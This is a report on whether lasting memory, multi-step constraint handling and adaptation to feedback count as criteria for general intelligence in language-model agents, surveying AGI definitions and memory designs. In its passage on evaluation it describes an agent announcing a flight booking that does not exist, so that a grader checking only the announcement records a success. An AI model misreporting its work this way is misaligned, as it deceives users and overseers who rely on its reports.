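# Memory across sessions, multi-step constraint handling and adaptation to feedback as criteria for general intelligence in language-model agents

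## What a language-model agent is and what a criterion for general intelligence must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle most of the intellectual work people do, rather than a single job such as chess. The term has no agreed definition. The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), describes how its meaning has shifted. He writes that AI achieved AGI several years ago by some older definitions, but that current systems still lack essential faculties by others. The confusion arises partly because people conflate how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, whereas the first large language models could attempt many kinds of task but were barely articulate.

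Some definitions of AGI include abilities that early chatbots lacked: remembering across sessions, satisfying many constraints over many steps, and changing behaviour in response to feedback. Companies now sell systems that do something like each of these. Whether that counts towards general intelligence depends on how the systems work and on what a person means by including an ability in a definition.

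### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The result depends on the passage and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and normally fixed during use. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write this as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt, a is the answer, and f is unchanged by use.

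A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at one time, including the prompt and the answer it is producing. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives a size of one million tokens for newer Claude models, enough for several long novels. It compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the training data. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so more text is not always better.

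A function like this can write an itinerary but cannot book a seat. For that, developers put the model inside a harness, the software that feeds it input, carries out its actions and determines which information it receives again. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives the harness further jobs, such as storing state, recovering from failures and deciding when to stop. An agent is a model running in a loop inside such a harness. The model writes a request in a fixed format, say for flights on 12 May. The harness recognises the request, queries the airline's system and appends the reply to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, perhaps with another request, until it produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. Each turn of the loop calls the same function again, with only the text changed.

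In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) proposes four minimum conditions: a loop, tools, management of what enters and leaves the context window, and at least one control, such as a spending limit, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Macedo argues for these conditions by considering what happens when one is removed. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and without any control, nobody can tell whether it did what it reported. Macedo treats memory across sessions as an optional refinement and does not require learning at all. Van Duijn and colleagues do require agents to use feedback from the world to adapt how they act. If an agent is defined more plainly as a model in a loop with tools, it may well have neither lasting memory nor lasting adaptation.

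### What survives the end of a session

A session is one continuous run or conversation. When it ends, the harness clears the context, and the model's weights remain unchanged. In the next session, the model has no access to what happened unless another part of the system saved a record of it.

Users of chat products rarely notice this, because the software resends the earlier turns with each new message. Programmers who call Claude directly have to do it themselves. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the service as stateless by default, so each request must include the full conversation history. A programmer can write some of the earlier replies in that history by hand, and Claude will continue from them. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its own servers,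 but a thread expires five minutes after the last request.

Telling a model a fact therefore has a short-lived effect. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the expert systems of the 1980s, which kept an explicit list of facts that a user could extend. If someone tells a language model that a company has a new chief executive, the model can use the fact for the rest of the session, but the next user gets no benefit. Further training on the new information (fine-tuning) can change the weights, but the paper describes it as costly and inefficient.

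In VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem*, Anthropic's engineers say the core difficulty of long-running agents is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Most of the remedies involve storing text. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can create, read, edit and delete files that persist between sessions. In compaction, the system replaces a long history with a shorter state, often a summary, and the model continues from there. This can keep a single job going past the limit of the context window.

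Both techniques require a choice about what to keep. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the harness by this choice, as a system for giving the model everything useful at each step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. That is easier to state than to do, since nobody knows in advance which details a later step will need. Anthropic's engineers raise the problem in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, and their answer is to keep a complete log outside the context window from which the agent can fetch old events. (They call the log itself the "session", a second sense of the word.)

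### A travel assistant

Suppose a company asks an agent to book travel for a team of six attending a conference in two months. The work takes several weeks and many short sessions, because people reply slowly and fares change. The budget is 9,000 euros. Everyone must arrive by Monday evening, and one person cannot leave before Sunday. Another has a passport that requires a transit visa in some of the countries where the cheap flights stop.

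The engineer mentions her passport in the first week. In the third week a fare drops, and the agent starts a new session to rebook her. If the route it picks reflects what she said, the agent has shown memory across sessions, because information gained in one session changed its behaviour in a later one. It does not matter which part of the system stored the information. A note about the passport would not qualify if it sat in a file that the agent never opened in a later session.

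Constraint handling means finding a course of action that meets several conditions at once, and keeping to it. The cheapest route for the engineer breaks the visa rule. A direct flight avoids the visa but costs 400 euros more, so the agent has to save that amount on somebody else's fare, and moving that person to a cheaper, earlier flight adds a hotel night. Each booking can look fine by itself while the whole set exceeds the budget. The agent also has to keep following the conditions as it works, so that a limit it read at step 2 still applies at step 60.

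Adaptation to feedback is a lasting improvement in behaviour caused by information about how earlier behaviour went. If the agent books a 40-minute connection and the traveller objects that she would never make it, repairing that one ticket is not enough. The agent should also stop booking 40-minute connections for the other five travellers, preferably without starting to reject good 90-minute ones.

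These abilities overlap. A correction can improve next month's bookings only if it is retained until then, so adaptation that outlasts a session needs memory across sessions. Memory does not guarantee adaptation, because an agent can keep a word-for-word record of the complaint and still book the same connection again. Many corrections are also new constraints, which the agent must reconcile with the old ones.

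### Four meanings of "criterion"

Someone who calls memory a criterion for general intelligence could be making any of four claims, and evidence that refutes one may not weaken the others.

The claim may be that memory across sessions is a necessary condition for general intelligence, that is, if a system is generally intelligent, then it has such memory. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, when "if p, then q" is true, q is necessary for p and p is sufficient for q. A single generally intelligent system without memory across sessions would refute the claim. A person who can no longer form lasting memories, but who still reasons and converses well over the course of an hour, is an obvious candidate. Defenders could reply that such a person has lost general intelligence, or that they meant some other kind of memory, and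 without an agreed definition of AGI it is hard to hold them to either answer.

A condition is sufficient for general intelligence if only generally intelligent systems meet it, so a system that meets it but plainly lacks general intelligence is a counterexample. Counterexamples are easy to find for each of the three abilities alone. An airline's website can remember a seat preference between visits, timetabling software satisfies thousands of constraints, and a spam filter improves when users correct it. Having all three abilities together is a much stronger condition, so a counterexample is harder to find.

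Philosophers have had a similar dispute over the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Ned Block imagined a creature, Blockhead, whose every response comes from a gigantic look-up tree. It would behave like a person for a lifetime, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. One reply is that nobody could build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a calculation by McDermott that the number of entries in a table for only 50 conversational exchanges would be more than 22,000 digits long. This reply defends the test only for systems that can physically exist, not for every conceivable system. Even that narrower defense is incomplete, because ruling out look-up tables does not rule out every other way of imitating intelligence.

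The Turing test also has opposite interpretations. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Turing considered doing well sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play the game badly. Floridi and Chiriatti, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consider passing necessary but not sufficient, so an intelligent machine that failed would contradict their view but not Turing's.

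A weaker claim is that the ability is a statistical indicator, meaning that systems with more of it tend to have more general intelligence. A single exception does not refute this claim, because the relevant evidence is the pattern of scores across many systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains why the pattern matters. A capability is a construct, which researchers cannot measure directly as they would height, so they infer it from several imperfect measurements. Different tests of memory should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of unrelated things (discriminant validity). The indicator would fail if memory scores tracked only the size of the context window, or if they were unrelated to the other abilities people associate with general intelligence.

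Researchers disagree about how much correlations can establish. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an account on which a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs, so correlations are the main evidence. Messick's rival account (1989) focuses on the evidence and assumptions that link a score to a particular interpretation and use. On his view, the same benchmark could be a good guide for choosing a travel assistant and a poor one for deciding whether AGI exists.

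Finally, the ability may be one component of a score that gives each ability on a list a share of the points and adds them up. A system without memory then scores lower, and no single case can refute the scheme. The objections that work are that one component duplicates another or that the weighting produces absurd totals. With ten equally weighted abilities, for example, a system with no memory could reach 90 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on how the components are combined. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, includes among its options a weighted total that must reach a threshold and a rule that every check must pass. The second rule makes each component necessary for passing.

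### The ability, the test and the system under test

All four claims concern abilities, but researchers have only test results. A test has construct validity, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it, if it measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question's wording. Prompt format and context length can lower a language model's score in much the same way.

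A grader can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a travel-booking agent. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, and a grader that checks only the announcement will record a success. Anthropic's guide therefore distinguishes the transcript, which includes the announcement, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists. The guide also reports a false failure in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected solution, but the grader marked it wrong. One success is also weak evidence that users can rely on an agent, because an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time.

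Another question is whether memory is an ability of the model or of the larger system. When the travel assistant takes the engineer's passport into account in week three, the model's weights are the same as in week one, and a file holds the fact. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) places agency in the coupling of the model with its harness, and memory could be treated the same way. Van Duijn and colleagues draw a comparison with Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 argument that a notebook its owner reliably consults can play the role of biological memory and should then count as part of the owner's cognitive system. The comparison seems fair for deployed agents, but it depends heavily on how reliably the model uses its files. The model has to write down the right thing, open the file at the right moment and act on what it finds, and two models with identical files could differ in how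 well they do each of these.

The harness can also compensate for a weakness that a later model does not have. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not behave this way, so the resets were no longer needed. A benchmark score from either combination would reflect both the model and an engineering decision. Researchers can partly separate the two by ablation, removing one component, such as the memory file, and measuring how much performance changes. They can also run several models in the same harness.

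Whether the model or the whole system matters depends on the claim. A company choosing a travel assistant cares about the whole system and has little reason to ask where the passport note is stored. But OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived with Astra, reported by Musser, was about a model. A model's high score inside an elaborate harness supports such a claim only once someone has worked out how much of the score came from the harness.

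## Which definitions of general intelligence name these abilities

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Published definitions are more explicit, but they differ widely in how they treat memory, constraint handling and adaptation. A few count these abilities toward a score. Others don't mention them but require some broader success that would be hard to achieve without them. Some writers think learning from experience is what separates AGI from today's models.

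### Ten components at 10 percent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and measures this with a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 means AGI.

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many kinds of test and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating digits also tend to be good at repeating words, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it and narrow ones such as associative memory at the bottom. Most major individual intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

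Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 percent and described tasks for the narrow abilities inside them. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Component (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
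| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework still had no scores for models newer than these two, so the table only shows results up to 2025.

Memory across sessions corresponds closely to long-term memory storage. A tester gives the AI some information, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story or the hobbies of several invented people, and asks about it in a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experience. Linking previously unrelated things earns up to 4 percent, remembering the gist of stories and events 3 percent, and exact recall 3 percent. The tester has to disable external tools, but the rule mentions only internet search, so it is unclear whether an agent's own notes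 file would be excluded. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and search as workarounds that mask missing memory, and they suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

Constraint handling appears as planning, a part of on-the-spot reasoning worth 1 percent. One sample task asks for a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, where a day of travel counts for both cities. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. London has direct flights to both other cities, but there are none between Bucharest and Reykjavik, so London has to come in the middle. Starting in Bucharest would mean leaving on day 5 and missing the friend, so the answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. A system must score at least 90 percent on each of two planning benchmarks to earn the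 1 percent, and GPT-5 received it.

Adaptation is also a 1 percent item under on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. The item uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which one counts. The only feedback is "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. Fewer than 15 errors earns the point. The test measures how quickly someone responds to feedback within one session, so a system could pass without any lasting improvement. Personalization adherence, a 1 percent item under memory storage, is a better match for lasting adaptation. The user corrects the AI, for instance by asking it always to use the Oxford comma, and a week later the tester checks whether it does so unprompted.

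A system with full marks on these three abilities and zero on everything else would score 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 percent. Constraint handling arguably also needs deduction, worth 2 percent, which would raise the total to 14. On this definition, the three abilities are therefore far from sufficient for AGI. They are all necessary, however, because only 100 percent counts as AGI. A system that failed only the card-sorting test would score 99 percent and fall short, so the weights affect only how far from AGI a system seems to be.

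Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten components equally because they did not know which abilities matter most. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other tests, but they doubt that the same must hold for AI systems. The division into ten components was also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares them with a list of sixteen broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. The six left over from McGrew's list are sensory, motor or specific to one domain of knowledge. His list has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as two components. If they had combined these, storing new information would have counted for roughly half as much.

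Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem that a system could score 90 percent in total with no memory storage, which they call a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. Adding up points fits badly with that comparison, and a later proposal replaces the sum with averages that penalise imbalance.

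### A profile in which every faculty must hold up

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework that does not give a total score. This framework too has ten parts, called faculties, which include memory, learning and executive functions. Executive functions include planning and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking).

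They distinguish learning from memory by how each can fail. The travel assistant has failed to learn if it never takes in that the engineer's passport needs a transit visa, and its memory has failed if it learns this but forgets it by the third week. In a footnote, they add that many current systems learn only during training or within their context, and that a robust system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time.

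To compare a system with humans, researchers would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report what share of them the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues state that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so memory and learning are each necessary. They are more cautious about whether the ten faculties are sufficient. They only hypothesise that these cover what matters, and would want further scrutiny even of a system in the 99th percentile on all ten.

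Constraint handling is harder to find because it is split among planning, resolving contradictory goals and reasoning about time. Planning is only one element of executive functions, so a system that plans poorly might still pass on that faculty as a whole, depending on how researchers combine the scores, which Burnell and colleagues leave open.

The bigger disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is about what to test. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, and deliberately take no position on how it achieves its results. An agent that remembers using a notes file could pass their memory tests and still score zero on those of Hendrycks and colleagues. They acknowledge the drawback that a model then becomes more intelligent when somebody builds a better harness around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.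 Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. As a minimum safeguard, Burnell and colleagues would give human participants the same tools, so an agent with a notes file would be compared with people who have notebooks.

### Success in many environments

An older approach does not list any abilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the sentence into mathematics:

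Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is any rule that chooses the next action based on the whole history so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which this total never exceeds 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

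Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a game. The player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which wins half the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, always guessing 1 wins 18 percent of the time. A player who keeps count will notice the bias, switch to guessing 2 and win 81 percent of the time.

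The player who keeps count is using memory and feedback, but the formula lists neither as a separate requirement. They matter because the agent may consult its entire history and because reward is a form of feedback. The framework has no sessions, only one growing history. An agent whose context goes blank at intervals would lose reward wherever an early observation matters later, but it would still receive a score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a range from the simplest reactive agents to an optimal one. A high score therefore implies memory and adaptation, but there is no minimum score that excludes systems without them. Constraint handling gets no special place either, although an environment could give a reward only when the agent meets all of several conditions. The measure is purely theoretical and cannot be applied directly to a real agent,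 partly because no general procedure can compute K.

Legg and Hutter's discussion of time is perhaps more useful here than their formula. They ask whether a young child, who learns quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. They suggest that intelligence lies in learning and adapting as fast as a problem allows, since solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, and solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of options. As an example, they say Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened.

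### Acquiring new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. If two agents with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 attempts and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

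Chollet's definition comes close to making adaptation to feedback the whole of intelligence, but it does not require the new skill to last. An agent that mastered the game in 20 attempts and forgot it by the next session could score as well as one that remembered, if the test ended with the session. The definition also treats intelligence as a quantity but sets no threshold for AGI. According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks based on Chollet's ideas, warns that even a saturated score on its interactive test, ARC-AGI-3, should not count as proof of AGI.

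A widely used classification also treats learning new skills as what separates general systems from narrow ones. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by generality and by performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, explains that a system must have metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills, to count as general. Physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the performance levels as "emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (at least the 90th), "virtuoso" (at least the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone).

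This scheme therefore requires learning, but only a modest kind. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT in the lowest general category, "emerging AGI", in 2023, when its weights did not change in use. Picking up a task within one conversation must have been enough. One of their principles is to focus on what a system can do and ignore the process behind it, so they would have no reason to prefer learning in the weights to learning from stored notes. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the grid for making generality all or nothing and propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. On a graded scale, weak learning could lower a system's level without disqualifying it.

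Legg co-authored both the 2023 grid and Google DeepMind's 2026 framework. Memory is a separate faculty in the framework, but the grid has no separate requirement for it.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It names none of the three abilities. OODA Loop, a technology news site, attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a version that sets a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues object to using economic value to define AGI, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Their objection is strong against the profit threshold but weaker against the charter, because the iPhone can't do most economically valuable work. Sequoia Capital's *2026* defines AGI more loosely, as "the ability to figure things out". The investors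 who wrote it say they have no authority to propose a technical definition, but they think agents capable of long tasks already qualify.

The economic definition includes memory only if the work requires it. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that knowledge work does, since people with dense anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories, are not very employable for it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued similarly in 2025 that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. In Patel's example, nobody would learn the saxophone if each pupil made one attempt and left, and the teacher wrote down what went wrong for the next pupil to read before trying.

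The saxophone example suits the argument rather well because a saxophonist's skill is partly physical and very hard to write down, while a rule against 40-minute connections fits in a sentence. How much memory the economic definition requires, and of what kind, depends on how much of a job relies on skills that are hard to write down and how much relies on rules that are easy to state. That is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between occupations.

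### Continual learning as the defining mark

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, takes the strongest position. In the newsletter Stratechery in September 2026, Thompson responded to Huang's announcement by writing that "AGI is AI that learns continuously" and that Astra therefore does not qualify. Thompson presumably means a system that has the breadth of current models and also keeps learning, since the definition read literally would include a spam filter. On that reading, continual learning is the only necessary condition still missing.

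Thompson's evidence is the advice Claude gave him in August, when he was planning a home server. Claude badly misjudged the price of memory chips. Its training data ended in January, when prices were high but much lower than they later became, and it kept recommending that he wait for them to fall. Thompson attributes the error to the model's weights not being updated. The example shows that stale knowledge does harm, but a stored note of the August prices might have fixed the advice without any change to the weights.

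Thompson considers but rejects the idea that AGI appeared in early 2025 with Claude Code, a harness in which the model writes copious notes to files and reads them back later. He argues that the notes only simulate continuous learning while the model stays frozen. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) replied the same day, accepting the definition but questioning how much the difference between simulated and real learning matters. His coding agent had built up 7 megabytes of notes, and he found the result "almost indistinguishable from learning". The two agree on the criterion and largely on the facts, but differ on whether learning has to happen inside the model.

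In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of how programs improve through trial and reward), objects to the phrase "continual learning" on the grounds that all learning is continual. He and his former student Khurram Javed, who also appears on the podcast, base their case for learning without end on what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that whatever an agent knows is an approximation, which it has to keep updating. This seems plainly true of the fares and visa rules a travel assistant uses. As with Thompson's server, though, the need for new information does not determine where the system must keep it.

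Sutton calls learning a central part of the mind, along with having a goal, but does not treat it as sufficient. He estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) surveyed lifelong learning in language-model agents and make the milder claim that it is a crucial component for advancing AGI.

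*Real AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the meaning of "general" implies an ability to learn. Humans can think about any topic with some success. A system that could do the same would have to handle topics absent from its training data, so it must learn while in use. This is a reasonable argument for requiring a system to learn something new during a session. It gives less support to requiring retention afterwards, because a model can work through an unfamiliar topic in its context window and then lose what it learned. The post counts the context window as the equivalent of one of four human types of continuous learning, so its requirement is looser than Thompson's.

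### All three abilities together

No established researcher or institution appears to have proposed that memory across sessions, constraint handling and adaptation to feedback are together sufficient for general intelligence, though a few authors come close.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) lists essential requirements that include learning incrementally in real time, adapting or unlearning existing knowledge and skills, and abstract reasoning with planning. These largely overlap with the three abilities considered in this report. The paper also lists language, concept formation and several other requirements, and it does not claim that meeting them all is sufficient for general intelligence.

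*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, describes a first stage, "competent AGI", in which software carries out interrelated tasks over days, identifies gaps in its own knowledge and refines its actions using contextual memory and self-critique. Forrester concludes that Astra has reached this stage, but acknowledges that what Astra learned in the main example was gone when the run ended, so memory across sessions evidently was not a condition. Forrester's broader definition also requires collaboration and tool-building. The first stage requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision, which most people would not call general.

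The definition that most closely matches these three abilities comes from a personal essay by the blogger Hadi Nayebi. He argues that existing parts were enough to build "practical" AGI months ago, meaning a system that learns a profession, works for weeks, improves with experience and does not need constant watching. In his view, the hard part of professional work is to stay on every step, remember the constraints and avoid repeating mistakes. He would achieve this with a harness that keeps a list of jobs on disk, prevents the agent from stopping while any job is open, and requires it to record what it learned before closing one. His evidence is a thought experiment comparing two copies of a model after a year in the same profession, one with such a harness and one without, and he reports no measurements. In his account, the three abilities produce general intelligence only when combined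 with a language model that can already read, write and reason.

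## What memory across sessions is and how deployed agents keep it

It is hard to judge between Thompson and Reece without knowing what an agent writes in its notes, when it writes them and how it finds the right one months later. Companies handle these steps in several ways, each of which fails differently.

### What counts as memory

Memory across sessions has to change behaviour in a later session. An ablation can test this by running the later session twice, once with what the system kept and once without it. If the travel assistant books the same flights both times, its files made no difference to that task, however large they are.

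A long context window does not pass this check by itself, because the harness clears it when the session ends. However, a user can keep one conversation open for months and rely on compaction to summarize it whenever it gets too long. This is strictly a single session, but it gives the user much the same benefit as memory across sessions, with the same risk that a summary drops something important.

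Knowledge from training doesn't count as memory across sessions, since the model had it before the first session and has it for every user. The distinction is less clear when developers train a new model on old conversations. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that Google does not train Gemini directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but does train on prompts and responses to improve the product over time. This training may improve the next model for everyone, but it isn't meant to help Gemini recall what one person said.

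Mere storage is the easiest thing to mistake for memory. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, make the difference explicit with a formula for how an agent picks its next action:

a_t ∼ π(a_t | I, o_t, m_t)

Here a_t is the action at step t, I is the fixed instructions, o_t is what the agent currently observes, and m_t is what it has just retrieved from its memory store, M. The formula does not include all of M, so a note can affect a booking only if the agent retrieves it. Luo and colleagues define agent memory as an external store, which would exclude changes to the weights, but the broader definition used here includes them.

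### Events, facts and procedures

Psychologists distinguish memory for events (episodic), for facts (semantic) and for how to do things (procedural), and agent designers have borrowed the terms. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *Graph-based Agent Memory*: an agent might keep the information that a customer cancelled an order, that Paris is the capital of France, and the standard steps for a routine job.

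A single complaint can give an agent an event, a fact and a procedure to remember. Suppose a traveller objects on 3 March to a 40-minute connection in Frankfurt, where she would have to collect a bag and check it in again. The agent could record the event with those details, the fact that she dislikes short connections, or a procedure such as checking the length of every connection before booking. The fact and the procedure are shorter and easier to apply, but they leave out Frankfurt and the bag. Without those details, the agent can't tell later whether she would accept 50 minutes at a small airport with hand luggage.

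Luo and colleagues describe agent memory as developing in three stages, from events to rules. In the storage stage, an agent keeps mostly unaltered records of what happened. In the reflection stage, it criticises or corrects a record before saving it. In the experience stage, it compares many similar records and extracts rules that are much shorter than the records. They add that a later stage may keep features of an earlier one, which seems wise because an agent that has discarded its records cannot check whether a rule was right.

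Human procedural memory includes skills such as riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how, whereas an agent's procedural memory is usually a text file of instructions. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues covers procedures that can be written down as instructions. The tester teaches the AI an arbitrary cipher with a name, and in a later session asks it to encrypt a message with that cipher.

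### Replaying the history

The simplest method is to save the full transcript of every session and load all of it into the context window when the next session starts. The harness saves text continuously and never has to search it, and the model receives the original wording, including details that nobody knew would matter.

The difficulty with replaying every past conversation is length. In *Memori*, Borro, Macarini and colleagues (2026) compare replay with their commercial memory product on questions about long conversations. The full history came to about 26,000 tokens per question, while the product supplied about 1,300. Replay cost 20 times as much but was more accurate (88 percent against 82), though the replay figure comes from an earlier study. They call replay impractical for real products, but 26,000 tokens is a small part of a modern context window. An assistant that gathered that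 much text every week would take about nine months to fill a million tokens.

Other histories are too long for the context window from the start. Venkatachary estimates that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed Gemini's million-token window by orders of magnitude. The harness then has to leave something out. The crudest rule is to drop the oldest material first, which would discard the engineer's mention of her passport from the first week while keeping last Tuesday's small talk.

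### Searchable stores

Instead of supplying everything, a system can search for the few pieces that seem relevant. In the usual design, a program splits old conversations into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. When a new request arrives, the program converts that as well and measures how closely the two lists q and m point in the same direction:

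similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The harness adds the highest-scoring passages to the model's context. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Raw conversation is full of pleasantries and false starts, so Borro and colleagues use a background program to extract facts from it as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "engineer – needs – transit visa". The program also writes a short summary of each conversation and links every triple to the summary of its conversation. To answer a question, the system finds triples by combining similarity of meaning with keyword matching, then supplies them with their summaries, which give some of the reasons behind the facts.

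Search fails when the relevant memory does not resemble the request. "Find the cheapest flight to Montreal" has little in common with a remark about a passport, and the agent can connect them only once it notices that the cheapest route stops in a country whose transit rules apply to the engineer. For this reason, Yang and colleagues favour storing memories as a graph. Each person, document or event is a node, and labelled links join the nodes, so a program can follow a path from the engineer to her passport, then to the countries that require a visa, and then to the airports to avoid. This works only if a person or program made the right links when storing the information.

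Luo and colleagues point out that outdated information often causes failures with no visible sign, because it stays as relevant in meaning as it was when it was true. "She lives in Lisbon" matches a question about her nearest airport as well as "she has moved to Porto" does. Borro and colleagues tell the model to prefer the most recent memory when two conflict. This works for the move to Porto if the search finds both entries, but it would go wrong if the later remark was a joke or described a one-week stay. Their product did much worse than full replay on questions about time, and they attribute this to isolated triples, which often lose the context needed to follow a change.

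### Notes the agent writes itself

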